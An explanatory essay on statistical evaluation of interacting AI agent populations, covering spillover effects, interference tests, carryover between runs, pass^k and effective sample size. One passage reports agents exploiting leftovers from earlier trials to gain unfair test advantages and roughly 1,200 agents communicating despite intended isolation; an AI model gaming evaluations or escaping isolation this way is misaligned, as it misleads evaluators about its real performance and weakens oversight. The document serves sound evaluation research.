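For any one agent, the share of treated neighbours contains the same information as their number, but the two measures group agents differently when an evaluator averages across them. A share of one half groups an agent that has two treated neighbours out of four with one that has 200 out of 400, while a count of two groups the first agent with one that has two out of 400. The number of colleagues who assert a false claim might matter more for whether an agent repeats it, but the share might be a better guide if the agent tends to side with the majority of what it reads.

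A policing experiment shows how much such a mapping can leave out. Sävje (2021) describes it in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*. Researchers in Bogotá picked 756 of 1,919 high-crime streets at random and doubled police patrols there. To learn whether crime moved to other streets, they compared those within 250 metres of at least one street with doubled patrols to those farther away. If this mapping were correctly specified, a patrol 10 metres away would have the same effect as one 250 metres away, ten patrols would have the same effect as one, and a patrol 260 metres away would have no effect.

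Adding conditions makes the mapping more believable but creates other problems. Sävje points out that nobody can interpret a table of thousands of effects, and that most streets could never experience most of the conditions. An agent with two neighbours, for example, cannot have three upgraded neighbours, so the average for "three upgraded neighbours" is taken over a different set of agents from the average for "one upgraded neighbour".

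### How far effects reach

Hudgens and Halloran assumed partial interference, under which effects stay within known groups. If the 1,000 agents were divided among 20 separate queues of 50, an upgrade in one queue would not affect the other 19. According to Sävje, they also assumed stratified interference, under which only the proportion treated in a group matters. Together, the two assumptions give the last row of the table and reduce each agent's potential outcomes from 2^1000 to 100.

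The partial interference assumption fails if agents can switch to a less crowded queue or if a false claim spreads between groups. It also does not help when all 1,000 agents use one queue, because there is no second group to compare them with.

The share of a group that is treated doesn't show how far an effect travels within the group. *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference* (Leung, 2022) shows that common models of social interaction violate the assumption, made in many studies, that only direct neighbours matter. The paper instead makes the weaker assumption that influence fades with distance in the network. The false claim would behave roughly this way. If each agent repeats it 30% of the time after hearing it, the claim passes the first agent in a chain with probability 30%, the second with probability 9% and the third with probability 2.7%. Congestion wouldn't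 fade like this, because an agent ten messages away uses the same queue as a neighbour.

Xu and Forastiere (2026), in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, define a separate spillover effect for each network distance. They still assume that effects stay within a group or another broadly defined set of units. The effect at distance two is the difference in outcomes when units exactly two steps away have a high rather than a low probability of treatment, while the probability for the rest of the set stays fixed. For example, an evaluator might change the upgrade probability for neighbours' neighbours from 20% to 80% and hold it at 50% for everyone else in the group. This definition doesn't require summarising other units' treatments with a measure such as "share treated". Xu and Forastiere used it to estimate spillover from direct contacts and from contacts of contacts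 separately in a trial of maternal and child health care in Honduran villages.

### Agents, connections and whole populations

The evaluator also has to decide what to average over. Suppose 900 agents each send messages to 4 others and 100 agents each send messages to 64. The small senders send the false claim over 1% of their connections and the large senders over 10%. The rate is 1.9% when averaged over agents and 6.8% when averaged over connections, because the large senders account for 6,400 of the 10,000 connections. The per-agent figure describes a randomly chosen user's agent. Someone designing a message filter would want the per-connection figure.

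Small effects between pairs of agents can also add up. Every other agent loses 0.005 jobs when one agent is upgraded. That loss would be almost impossible to detect in any one pair, and would probably look too small to matter if someone did detect it, but the total across 999 agents outweighs the upgrade's benefit.

A population outcome describes the whole group. Some, such as the number of jobs the queue clears in a day, are totals of individual results. Others, such as a market price, are not defined for a single agent, so each run yields one value, however many agents took part.

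Any average can miss a change in risk. Suppose an upgrade left the 2% rate for the false claim unchanged but made previously independent agents all respond alike. The average would not change, but the probability that more than 100 of the 1,000 agents repeat the claim on the same day would rise from almost zero to 2%. If the operator is worried about a mass failure, the quantity to estimate is the change in that probability.

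### Starting from the decision

The most dependable rule is to list the policies the decision-maker can choose between and compare them on the outcome the decision-maker cares about. Loomba and Eckles (2025) argue for a version of this rule in *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks*. They recommend the expected average outcome, which averages over all units and all the assignments a policy could produce. In the example, this is μ(p), and comparing μ(1) with μ(0) gives the −3.

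Researchers more often estimate the average outcome at each level of exposure and infer a policy from that. Loomba and Eckles show that this can fail even when the exposure mapping is exactly right. A version of their argument with numbers makes the reason clear. Suppose half the agents have 2 neighbours and half have 10, and having exactly one upgraded neighbour raises some agents' output by 4 jobs. In one population only the agents with 2 neighbours benefit, and in another only the agents with 10 do. The average gain from having exactly one upgraded neighbour is 2 jobs in both populations. The operator can't give every agent exactly one upgraded neighbour, however, and can only choose what share of agents to upgrade at random:

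| Who benefits | Average gain, 10% upgraded | Average gain, 50% upgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with 2 neighbours | 0.36 jobs | 1.00 jobs |
| Agents with 10 neighbours | 0.77 jobs | 0.02 jobs |

Treating 50% of agents is the better policy in one population and treating 10% is better in the other, even though the two populations have identical averages by exposure. Those averages don't show which agents are likely to receive which exposure. Loomba and Eckles found the same problem in data from a field experiment on insurance, where the averages by number of treated neighbours determined the result of treating nobody but were compatible with a wide range of results for treating any other share of people.

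The expected average outcome is sufficient only if the decision-maker values outcomes in proportion to their average, so it is not enough for decisions about failures that do more harm when they coincide. It also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Upgrading half the agents on the fixed-capacity queue leaves the average at 10 jobs because the upgraded agents gain what the others lose. An operator with obligations to the users of both groups should report each group's average separately.

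Direct and spillover effects remain useful for explaining a result and deciding what to change. A total effect of −3 suggests abandoning the new version. But if the direct effect is +2 and the spillover effect is −5, it may be better to fix how the new version resubmits jobs and keep the rest.

### When the exposure mapping is wrong

An evaluator of deployed agents will rarely know the correct exposure mapping, and statisticians disagree about what an effect means if the mapping is wrong. Sävje argues that researchers have used exposure mappings for two separate purposes. One is to define the effect of interest, such as the difference between having a patrolled street nearby and having none. The other is to assume that nothing else about the pattern of treatment matters. Sävje proposes using mappings only to define the effect.

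To do this, he replaces an agent's single outcome under exposure a with its expected outcome over all the assignments that would give it that exposure. If D_i is the exposure agent i receives and Z the random assignment, the expected exposure effect for n agents is

τ(a, b) = (1/n) Σ_i { E[Y_i(Z) | D_i = a] − E[Y_i(Z) | D_i = b] }

If the mapping is correct, τ(a, b) equals the ordinary effect. If it is wrong, a standard estimator that weights agents by their probability of exposure is still unbiased for τ(a, b), provided every agent could receive both exposures. The estimate becomes precise in large populations if the errors left by the mapping aren't strongly correlated across agents and the exposures aren't too closely linked.

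Sävje's simulation of a vaccine trial shows that correlated errors can stop estimates from improving as the population grows. Each person had a 50% chance of vaccination, and the disease vanished for everyone once the vaccinated share reached a threshold. With 10,000 people and a threshold of 52%, the disease vanished in about 0.003% of trials, and estimates improved steadily as the population grew. With a threshold of 50%, it vanished in about half of trials, and the error stopped shrinking. A test that upgrades half the agents would have the same problem if the queue tended to collapse when about half of them were upgraded.

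The expected exposure effect also depends on the experiment's design. Sävje considers what would have happened in Bogotá if the police had added patrols to whole square kilometres at a time. A street with no extra patrols within 250 metres would then usually have had few within 500 metres either, so the same comparison would have partly captured the effect of more distant patrols. Similarly, an evaluator who upgrades entire offices at once may get a different "neighbour effect" from one who upgrades agents individually, even though the agents behave identically.

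Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, accept Sävje's mathematics but reject his advice. In their model of policing, an analyst who is wrong about which blocks affect one another can obtain a spillover effect of almost any sign or size. Suppose the evaluator of the queue assumes that only an agent's four message contacts affect it. Upgrading all four lowers its output by 5 × 4/999, or 0.02 jobs, so the evaluator would report almost no spillover, although the true figure for a full rollout is −5 jobs. Auerbach and colleagues grant that a non-zero estimate is still evidence that some spillover exists, and that if all spillovers have the same sign, the estimate will have that sign too.

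An estimate of a direct effect can even have the wrong sign. Leung (2024), in *Causal Interpretation of Estimands Defined by Exposure Mappings*, imagines pairs of units in which treatment adds 1 to a unit's own outcome and 2 to its partner's. If the experimenter treats exactly one member of each pair, the treated units score 1 and the untreated units score 2. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of −1, although treatment raises every unit's own outcome by 1. Assigning treatment by a separate coin toss for each unit gives the correct answer of +1.

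Leung reports that Sävje has proved a weaker guarantee that needs only random assignment. The effect will be positive if every assignment that gives exposure a leads to a better outcome than every assignment that gives exposure b. Leung's pairs don't meet that condition, because an untreated unit with a treated partner does better than a treated unit with an untreated one. The guarantee would therefore seldom reassure an evaluator whose agents affect one another strongly.

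Much of this disagreement is about which quantity to estimate. The −0.02 correctly describes what happens to an agent when its four contacts upgrade and the rest of the population is assigned at random. It is useless for deciding on a full rollout, and Xu and Forastiere, who want to know how far interference extends, would call it biased. Sävje seems right about what an estimate means, and his critics seem right that an operator can't act on it without knowing more. Even a correct mapping wouldn't settle the matter, because Loomba and Eckles's objection would still apply.

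Park and Yang offer a partial reconciliation. They show that an analysis based on a wrong mapping estimates the closest approximation to the true policy effect that the mapping allows, as measured by average squared error in predicting outcomes. Their result is stronger for large populations in which treatment spreads both locally, through a network, and globally, for example through a market price. There, an analyst who models only one of these channels still recovers that channel's part of the spillover.

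The example population has both channels. Suppose useful messages from upgraded colleagues add up to 1 job a day to an agent's total, in proportion to the share of its contacts that are upgraded. Comparing agents whose four contacts are all upgraded with agents who have no upgraded contacts gives about +0.98, close to the true message effect of +1. But the spillover from a full rollout is −4, because the queue still reduces each agent's total by 5 jobs a day. To measure the queue effect, the evaluator needs a test that varies the share of upgraded agents across the whole population.

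## Checking whether runs and agents affect one another

To vary the share of upgraded agents across the whole population, an evaluator has to run the population several times, perhaps with 20% upgraded and then with 80%. The comparison is valid only if nothing left over from the first run changes the second. Such carryover is mostly an engineering problem, and an evaluator can look for it by inspecting the system. Detecting influence between agents within a run usually requires a statistical test.

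### Finished runs and separate runs

Casheekar and Tangirala split the engineering question into two conditions. Outcome finality means no later event can change the reported result. Cross-unit separation means one run can't change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome.

Whether a run's result is final and whether the run can affect the next one are separate questions. Suppose an agent submits a job just before the run ends at midnight. If the evaluator counts jobs completed by midnight, the count is final at midnight. If the evaluator counts jobs submitted that day that eventually finish, the count isn't final until the last job has finished or failed. Even then, the job may leave a file that the next run reads. Giving the next run a fresh copy of the system protects it, even while the old job is unfinished.

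| Route between runs | How an earlier run can change a later one | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | The later run finds a finished solution | Start from a fresh copy and check it against the original |
| Accounts | The earlier run changes settings or uses up an allowance | Give each run its own account |
| Services, such as databases | The later run reads a value that the earlier run wrote | Give each run its own storage area, or reset the value and read it back |
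| Queues | A job finishes after the later run has started | Wait for the job, or confirm that its cancellation worked |
| Retained memory | The agent carries its notes forward | Clear the memory, or treat the whole series as one run |

The order of these steps matters because, if the evaluator resets a database while a job is still pending, the job can write to it afterwards.

Casheekar and Tangirala showed that one run can change another's score, using a replay with no language model. They repeated a fixed series of tool calls, so any difference in scores came from how the evaluator handled the runs. In each pair, run A asked a local service to write a value after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, and run B then started with fresh task files. When both runs used the same service data, A's write changed B's score in 150 of 200 pairs. This happened in 0 of 200 pairs when each run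 had its own namespace (a separate storage area), and in 0 of 200 when the evaluator waited for A's write, reset the service and checked the value.

The 50 unaffected pairs were the ones with no delay, in which B's own set-up overwrote A's value. The rate was 75% because three of the four chosen delays were non-zero, so it does not indicate how often real benchmarks have this problem. The time of scoring also affected the replay's results. Scoring the service as soon as the agent stopped gave 50 successes out of 200, while waiting for the writes to finish gave 200 out of 200 for the same actions.

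Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent evaluation protocols. Eight explained explicitly what they reset or deliberately keep between runs, and two did so in part. Only three gave explicit evidence that they score runs separately: τ-bench, the coding benchmark SWE-bench and the security framework AgentCanary. None gave a complete rule for work still in progress when the agent stops. RE-Bench, for example, lets agents run long computations in the background, but its documentation doesn't explain what happens to them when time runs out. Only one person coded the documents. The protocols may also have safeguards that their public documentation omits, so the review is better evidence of what is documented than of how many scores are wrong.

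Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" to make such checks easier. It lists every operation or resource that may still matter after a run ends, with an identifier, such as a job number, that the evaluator can use to look up its current status in the system. The agent's own log isn't enough, because it may show only that a service accepted a request. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing remains, because the monitoring software may miss some effects.

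What earlier runs leave behind can raise scores as well as lower them. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the history of code changes from earlier trials. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research.

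So the intention to isolate runs is weak evidence that they were separate. Software testers check more directly by changing the order of the tests and seeing whether the results change. In the replay, A's write had no effect on B in any of 200 pairs when B ran first. An evaluator can likewise run a task alone, before a suspect run and after it, and compare the scores over enough repetitions to allow for chance.

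### What happens to pass^k

Contact between runs can badly distort pass^k, the chance that all k independent trials succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate passes three independent trials with probability 0.75³, or about 42%.

Suppose instead that a successful trial leaves its solution where later trials can find it, which raises their success rate from 75% to 95%. The first three trials then all succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 68%. The probability that the fourth, fifth and sixth trials all succeed is about 85%, because a solution is almost certainly available by then. Both figures are too high for a user whose copy of the same agent starts each task without a stored solution, since its probability of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or 42%.

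Separation doesn't rule out correlated failure, for instance when the test server has too little memory. Casheekar and Tangirala deliberately leave it out of their definition of separation, so an evaluator who reports pass^k has to check for correlated failure as well.

Even with independent trials, the evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, its pass^3 across the two tasks is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, or 43%. Cubing its average success rate of 70% would give only 34%.

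### Testing for influence with focal agents

The 1,000 agents in a run exchange messages and share a queue by design, so the evaluator already knows they are connected and needs to find out whether those connections change the outcome. The null hypothesis is that each agent's outcome depends only on its own version, which is the no-interference part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

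In 1925, the statistician Ronald Fisher developed a way to test the simpler hypothesis that the new version has no effect on any agent. If that is true, every agent would have had the same outcome under any assignment of versions. The evaluator can therefore redraw the assignment thousands of times on a computer, recalculate a test statistic each time, and see how unusual the real value is. This gives a valid p-value for a network of any size or shape.

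Fisher's method doesn't work directly for interference, because the null hypothesis allows an upgrade to affect the upgraded agent itself. If a redraw moves an agent from the old version to the new one, nobody knows how many jobs it would have completed. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, avoid this problem by using the outcomes of only some agents, which they call focal units:

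1. Choose the focal agents without looking at the assignment or the outcomes.
2. Keep each focal agent's version as it was in the real run.
3. Calculate a statistic from the focal agents' outcomes, such as the difference in jobs completed between those with upgraded contacts and those without.
4. Shuffle the versions among the other agents and recalculate the statistic. Under the null hypothesis the focal agents' outcomes stay the same, because their own versions haven't changed.
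5. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one.

An experiment might use six pairs of agents, with one focal agent in each pair. All six focal agents have the old version, and three of their partners have the new one. The focal agents with upgraded partners complete 7, 8 and 8 jobs, and the others complete 9, 10 and 11, so the averages differ by 2.3 jobs. There are 20 ways to choose which three partners have the new version, and only two give a difference at least this large in either direction, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Because the two groups don't overlap, this is the smallest p-value the experiment can produce, so no result could reach the usual 5% threshold.

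Athey and colleagues show that redrawing everyone's version, without setting aside focal agents, makes the test invalid if the treatment affects the people who receive it. In an example with pairs, no spillover and a direct effect of 1, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of about 16%. Bond and colleagues redrew everyone's version in a 2012 experiment on political mobilisation that involved 61 million people.

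The choice of statistic affects how often the test detects real interference, but not whether its p-value is valid. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) can therefore use machine learning in the test while keeping the p-value valid. A simpler improvement is to subtract the average outcome for each focal agent's version from that agent's outcome, so that the direct effect doesn't add noise.

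The test needs many focal agents, many other agents and many connections between the two groups, so the choice of focal agents matters. As Bhadra and Schweinberger explain, the test can detect only the effect of the other agents' versions on the focal agents' outcomes, so it misses any influence among the focal agents.

Choosing focal agents in advance can also waste some of them, because an evaluator who wants to know whether upgraded neighbours harm agents on the old version can't use focal agents that turn out to have the new one. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) shows how to choose focal agents after seeing which agents got the new version, provided that the shuffles take this choice into account.

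Athey and colleagues extend the method to test exposure mappings. To check whether influence stops at direct neighbours, the evaluator keeps the versions of the focal agents and their neighbours fixed and shuffles only the versions of agents further away.

### Comparing individual with group randomisation

Another test compares two ways of assigning the treatment. In *Detecting Network Effects* (2017), Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues grouped LinkedIn users into network clusters and randomly split the clusters between two arms. In one arm they randomized treatment by user, and in the other by whole cluster. Without interference, both arms estimate the same effect, so a difference larger than chance would explain is evidence of interference.

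Suppose, as before, that an upgrade in the example population adds 2 jobs directly and messages from upgraded contacts add up to 1 more. Individual randomisation gives an effect of about 2, because upgraded agents and the rest have similar shares of upgraded contacts. If every contact were in the agent's own cluster, group randomisation would give 3. But when Saveski and colleagues divided LinkedIn into 3,000 clusters, only 28.5% of connections were between members of the same cluster. With that share, group randomisation would give about 2.3, so the test would have to detect a difference of 0.3 instead of 1.

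Their first experiment tested a change to LinkedIn's feed on 20% of its users for two weeks. After adjustment for earlier activity, the estimated effect was 0.056 with individual randomisation and 0.077 with group randomisation, in units the researchers rescaled for confidentiality. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.42), and most of the uncertainty came from the clusters. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the data were compatible both with no interference and with a group estimate more than twice the individual one.

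A second experiment, on 36% of users for four weeks, initially gave p = 0.256. The researchers then subtracted each user's earlier activity, reported p = 0.048 and concluded that there was interference. This result is hard to accept as published because, according to their figures, the adjustment reduced both the difference and its standard deviation by a factor of about 1.8. The p-value depends on the ratio of the two, so it should hardly have changed.

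*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes Facebook's system, which by default uses an uneven version of this design, running both kinds of randomisation side by side. According to the paper, group randomisation can add enough noise to outweigh the reduction in bias. Running both at least lets the experimenter check afterwards whether group randomisation helped.

### Why a null result may mean little

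A test may find no interference because it has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect that exists. Athey and colleagues measured the power of their test on a friendship network of 599 school students, half of whom received a simulated treatment. Having only treated friends, rather than no treated friends, shifted a student's simulated outcome by 0.4 standard deviations. When the treatment also had a strong direct effect on the treated students, the best version of the test detected this spillover 53% of the time. Choosing focal students at random reduced this to 35%, and failing to adjust for the direct effect reduced it to 12% or less. A newer two-stage method, from *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026), detected an effect 23% of the time in one simulated setting with 40 focal units.

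Checking whether a recorded network is complete is harder still. In simulations, Athey and colleagues left half the friendships out of the recorded school network and made the missing ones half as influential as the rest. Their test detected the omission in about 11% of simulations. An evaluator who logs messages but not shared files could easily miss influence that passes through the files.

Athey and colleagues say they got similar results on an artificial network of the same size, but the best detection rate there was only about 15%. This is probably because its members had about ten contacts each, compared with five in the school. When half the population is treated, nearly every agent with many contacts has close to half of them treated, which leaves little variation for the test to use.

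The shared queue is the extreme case of this problem, because it connects each agent to all 999 others. If the evaluator upgrades exactly 500 agents, every shuffle also has 500 upgraded agents and therefore the same congestion. In the example where a full rollout costs each agent 5 jobs through congestion, a focal-agent test would give a positive result about 5% of the time, the same rate as if there were no interference. Group randomisation wouldn't help, since upgraded and non-upgraded offices use the same queue. With no message effects, both arms would give the direct effect of +2, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that there is no interference.

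*On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) proves that no test of an exposure mapping is uniformly consistent, meaning that no test becomes reliable against every possible violation as the population grows. Experimental data alone therefore can't validate a mapping, including the assumption that each agent is affected only by its own treatment. A test is more informative if the evaluator can rule out some violations on other grounds, for example by knowing that agents can reach one another only through a channel that the evaluator logs.

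Saveski and colleagues suggest using their test to decide whether ordinary individual randomisation is good enough. That is risky if a non-significant result is the only reason for trusting individual randomisation. Before running a test, the evaluator should work out how large a spillover would change the decision about the new version, then simulate how often the test would detect a spillover of that size. If it would do so only 15% of the time, a null result is weak evidence that there is no such spillover.

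### Isolating, modelling or merging

An evaluator who finds a connection between runs, or can't rule one out, can isolate the runs, model the connection, or merge the connected runs into one unit of analysis.

Isolation is best when the score should describe behaviour from a fresh start. It suits separate runs of the whole population, but isolating the agents within a run would remove the interactions the evaluator wants to measure. Isolating sessions would also be wrong for an assistant meant to remember earlier ones. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating such an assistant's continuing series of sessions as the unit.

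Merging runs is simple and makes the error bar more accurate, but it doesn't correct an average distorted by the runs' influence on one another. In the replay, merging turned 400 runs into 200 pairs, but A's write still changed B's score in 150 of them. B succeeded in 25% of pairs, compared with 100% when the runs had separate namespaces.

Modelling the connections between runs or agents keeps more of the data, because each run or agent can remain an observation as long as the error bars account for those connections. But the evaluator has to know what the connections are, which they can sometimes learn from the system's design but not from a non-significant test. If the 1,000 agents were split evenly across 20 queues and couldn't message agents in other queues, the evaluator could reasonably treat each queue's 50 agents as one unit. If all the agents shared one queue and could message any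 other agent, an evaluator without a credible model of both the queue and the messaging should count each run of 1,000 agents as a single observation.

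## Counting how much evidence an interacting population gives

When 1,000 agents interact in one run, their 1,000 outcomes share a single history. Treating those outcomes as independent observations is pseudoreplication, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's 1984 term for counting repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from separate units. Counting the whole run as one observation avoids this mistake but hides how much evidence the agents contribute. A formula from survey sampling gives a figure between 1 and 1,000.

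### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator carries out k independent runs with m agents each. One agent's outcome has variance σ², and the outcomes of two agents in the same run have correlation ρ. Adding up a run's outcomes brings in m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the run's average is

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over k runs divides this variance by k. If all km agents were independent, the variance would be σ²/(km). Dependence therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as it did for the number of failures among 100 agents. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, traces it to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent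 observations that would give the same precision.

The table shows four ways to split 1,000 agents into runs, all with ρ = 0.1. The last column gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, in standard deviations of one agent's outcome.

| Runs | Agents per run | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 | 0.11 |
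| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 10 | None |

One run of 1,000 agents gives about as much evidence as 10 independent observations. A run of a million agents would give hardly any more, because the effective sample size of a single run can't exceed 1/ρ.

The last row has no interval because an interval also depends on how many runs the evaluator used to estimate the variance. The multiplier in the usual formula rises from 1.96 to 2.01 with 50 runs, 2.26 with ten and 4.30 with three, and it is undefined with one. In simulations of texts grouped by author, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, also found that accurate intervals needed both the effective sample size and the right degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of groups minus one).

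### Estimating the correlation

The ρ in the formula is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between runs. The evaluator estimates it by comparing the variance of run averages with the variance among agents inside a run. Suppose the number of jobs per agent has a variance of 9 inside a typical run of 20 agents. If the agents were independent, run averages would have a variance of 9/20, or 0.45. If the run averages have a variance of 1.45 instead, differences between runs account for the extra 1.0, and ρ is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

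A single run produces only one average, so it gives no information about how much the average varies between runs. If 5% of the agents in that run repeat the false claim, the usual rate may be 5%, or it may be 2% in a population where the claim occasionally catches on. Estimating ρ from one run requires an added assumption, such as that agents far apart in the network are nearly independent.

The correlation can also be negative. If the shared queue always clears exactly 10,000 jobs a day, each job one agent completes leaves one fewer for the others, and the average is always 10 per agent. Then ρ is −1/999 and the design effect is zero, so an error bar that treated the agents as independent would be too wide. The same agents could have a strongly positive correlation for the false claim, so an evaluator needs a separate ρ for each outcome.

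Published intraclass correlations often can't be used in a design effect for agents that share a run, because they describe other groupings. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), for example, groups repeated trials by task, so its correlation shows how much of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) groups runs by the configuration of the agent system. A high correlation is desirable there, because it means that configurations can be reliably distinguished from a single run.

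### Does conversation make agents dependent?

SocCogEval, an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on copies of one model, is the most direct test so far of whether interacting agents count as separate observations. In each of two scenarios, a community grant and a workforce budget, they compared eight runs in which the copies talked to each other with five runs in which they never did. For each copy, they added up the absolute changes in its scores on five personality traits and averaged this "drift" over the run.

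In the grant scenario, average drift was 1.68 with conversation and 0.76 without it, a difference of 0.917. In the workforce scenario, the difference was 0.912. The copies that did not converse drifted because the model chose its questionnaire answers partly at random. Without that randomness, their drift fell to zero and the differences grew to 1.23 and 1.09.

The researchers ran a permutation test on the differences, treating each run as one unit. There are 1,287 ways to choose which eight of the 13 runs had the conversations. In the grant scenario, only the real choice gives a difference as large as 0.917, so p is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the workforce scenario, p is 0.0039. They later ran five more models with the same numbers of runs. The difference was significant in both scenarios for two of them and in one scenario for a third. It was close to zero for GPT-4.1-mini, and GLM-4.7-Flash's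 answers were too erratic to be informative.

The experiment gives good evidence that conversation shifted the average drift on the main model. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that it "breaks replicate independence", but a shift in the mean doesn't by itself imply dependence between agents. If talking raised every copy's drift by 0.9 and left the remaining variation unrelated across copies, the copies would be as independent as before, only with a higher average.

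The control copies wrote alone and exchanged no messages, so conversation can't have made them dependent. They still drifted 0.69 and 0.71 more than the silent copies. The gaps between talking and writing alone, 0.23 and 0.20, were not significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392).

Zheng and colleagues also report intraclass correlations, which would show any dependence. When an estimated correlation is negative, they set the design effect to 1.

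| Scenario | Condition | Agents | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Conversation | 64 | −0.079 | 1.00 | 64 |
| Grant | None | 40 | 0.129 | 1.91 | 21 |
| Workforce | Conversation | 64 | 0.034 | 1.24 | 52 |
| Workforce | None | 40 | 0.043 | 1.30 | 31 |

Zheng and colleagues warn that treating the copies as independent would overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. That figure comes from copies that did not talk to each other. In both scenarios, the correlation was lower when the copies talked.

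These estimates are too imprecise to show that conversation reduces dependence. If the true correlation were zero, estimates from eight runs of eight agents would have a standard error of about 0.07, and estimates from five runs about 0.09, so none of the four estimates is clearly different from zero. The estimate of 0.034 is also compatible with a true correlation of 0.2, which would give a design effect of 2.4. The experiment's setup may also have lowered the estimates, because each conversing run consisted of two separate groups of four with different briefs. Only 12 of the 28 pairs of agents in each of these runs could talk, and any difference between the two groups counts as variation within the run.

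One population still counts as one replicate, but for a different reason. *GYROval* cites an argument by Abadie and colleagues that the need to group observations depends on how researchers sampled them and assigned the treatment, not just on whether members of a group resemble each other. Zheng and colleagues switched conversation on or off for whole runs, so whole runs are the right units for that comparison, even if the intraclass correlation is close to zero.

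Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much agents' opinions varied, which comes closer to measuring dependence. They had 25 agents with assigned personas discuss contested topics for ten rounds, using three small open models, and compared each group with the same agents working alone. Opinions ended up less varied in the groups in 98 of 108 comparisons, although even the agents working alone lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions. In 53 runs, every agent that held a position ended on the same side.

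Agents can agree without being correlated in the sense of ρ. If a model's agents favour the same side every time they discuss a topic, run averages hardly vary and one run predicts the next. If the winning side changes from run to run, ρ is close to 1 and one run is a poor guide to the others. An evaluator has to repeat the discussion to tell these cases apart.

The 108 comparisons also aren't independent. Fadel and colleagues ran each starting population on three networks and compared all three runs with the same solo run, so the comparisons form 36 sets. They caution that sets sharing a random seed aren't independent replications either. Pseudoreplication can therefore occur between runs as well as within them.

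### What another agent adds

The table for 1,000 agents assumed that ρ stays at 0.1 however large a run is. That may be wrong, since two randomly chosen agents might have less in common in a population of 1,000 than in a group of 20. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let the correlation change with the number of agents N, as ρ = cN^(−β). Putting this into the formula for effective sample size and dividing by N gives the share of the agents that effectively count:

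R(N) = 1 / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)]

The exponent β determines what happens as a team grows:

- If β is 0, the effective size never exceeds 1/c.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c.
- If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted this law to teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three sets of exam questions. The copies answered once, then revised their answers twice after reading the others' responses. With this kind of debate, β was about 0 on all three sets, and the ceilings were between 1.2 and 1.8 agents. On GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers, increasing the team from five agents to 30 raised the effective size only from about 1.5 to 1.8.

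When each copy instead reread only its own earlier answer, β on GSM-Hard was about 0.25, and 30 agents had an effective size of about 6. Even at that β, doubling the effective size would take roughly 16 times as many agents. On the two multiple-choice sets, β stayed close to 0 with or without debate.

The law predicts well within the tested range, where fits to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the efficiency of larger teams with an average error of 5.5%. But the main measure of effective size is based on how varied a team's answers are, which isn't the same as how many independent observations the team provides. Thirty agents that give many different wrong answers score high. When Bertalanič and Fortuna used correlations between right and wrong answers instead, β on GSM-Hard was about 0 in every condition and the ceilings were between 1.1 and 1.4.

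Communication also wasn't the main source of the correlation. On MMLU-Hard, one of the multiple-choice sets, the correlation in correctness was already 0.96 before the agents read anything from one another and 0.92 after the debate. Copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, Bertalanič and Fortuna found a correlation of 0.74 with debate, compared with 0.33 when agents reread their own answers and 0.04 when they read responses to unrelated questions. Debate did create dependence, but the raw correlation would have hidden most of it.

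Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend mixing model families, which raised the fitted ceiling on effective team size from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard. The measured gain with 30 agents was smaller, from an effective size of 1.12 for single-model teams to 1.34 for mixed teams. The fitted curve implies about 1.8 for mixed teams with that many agents.

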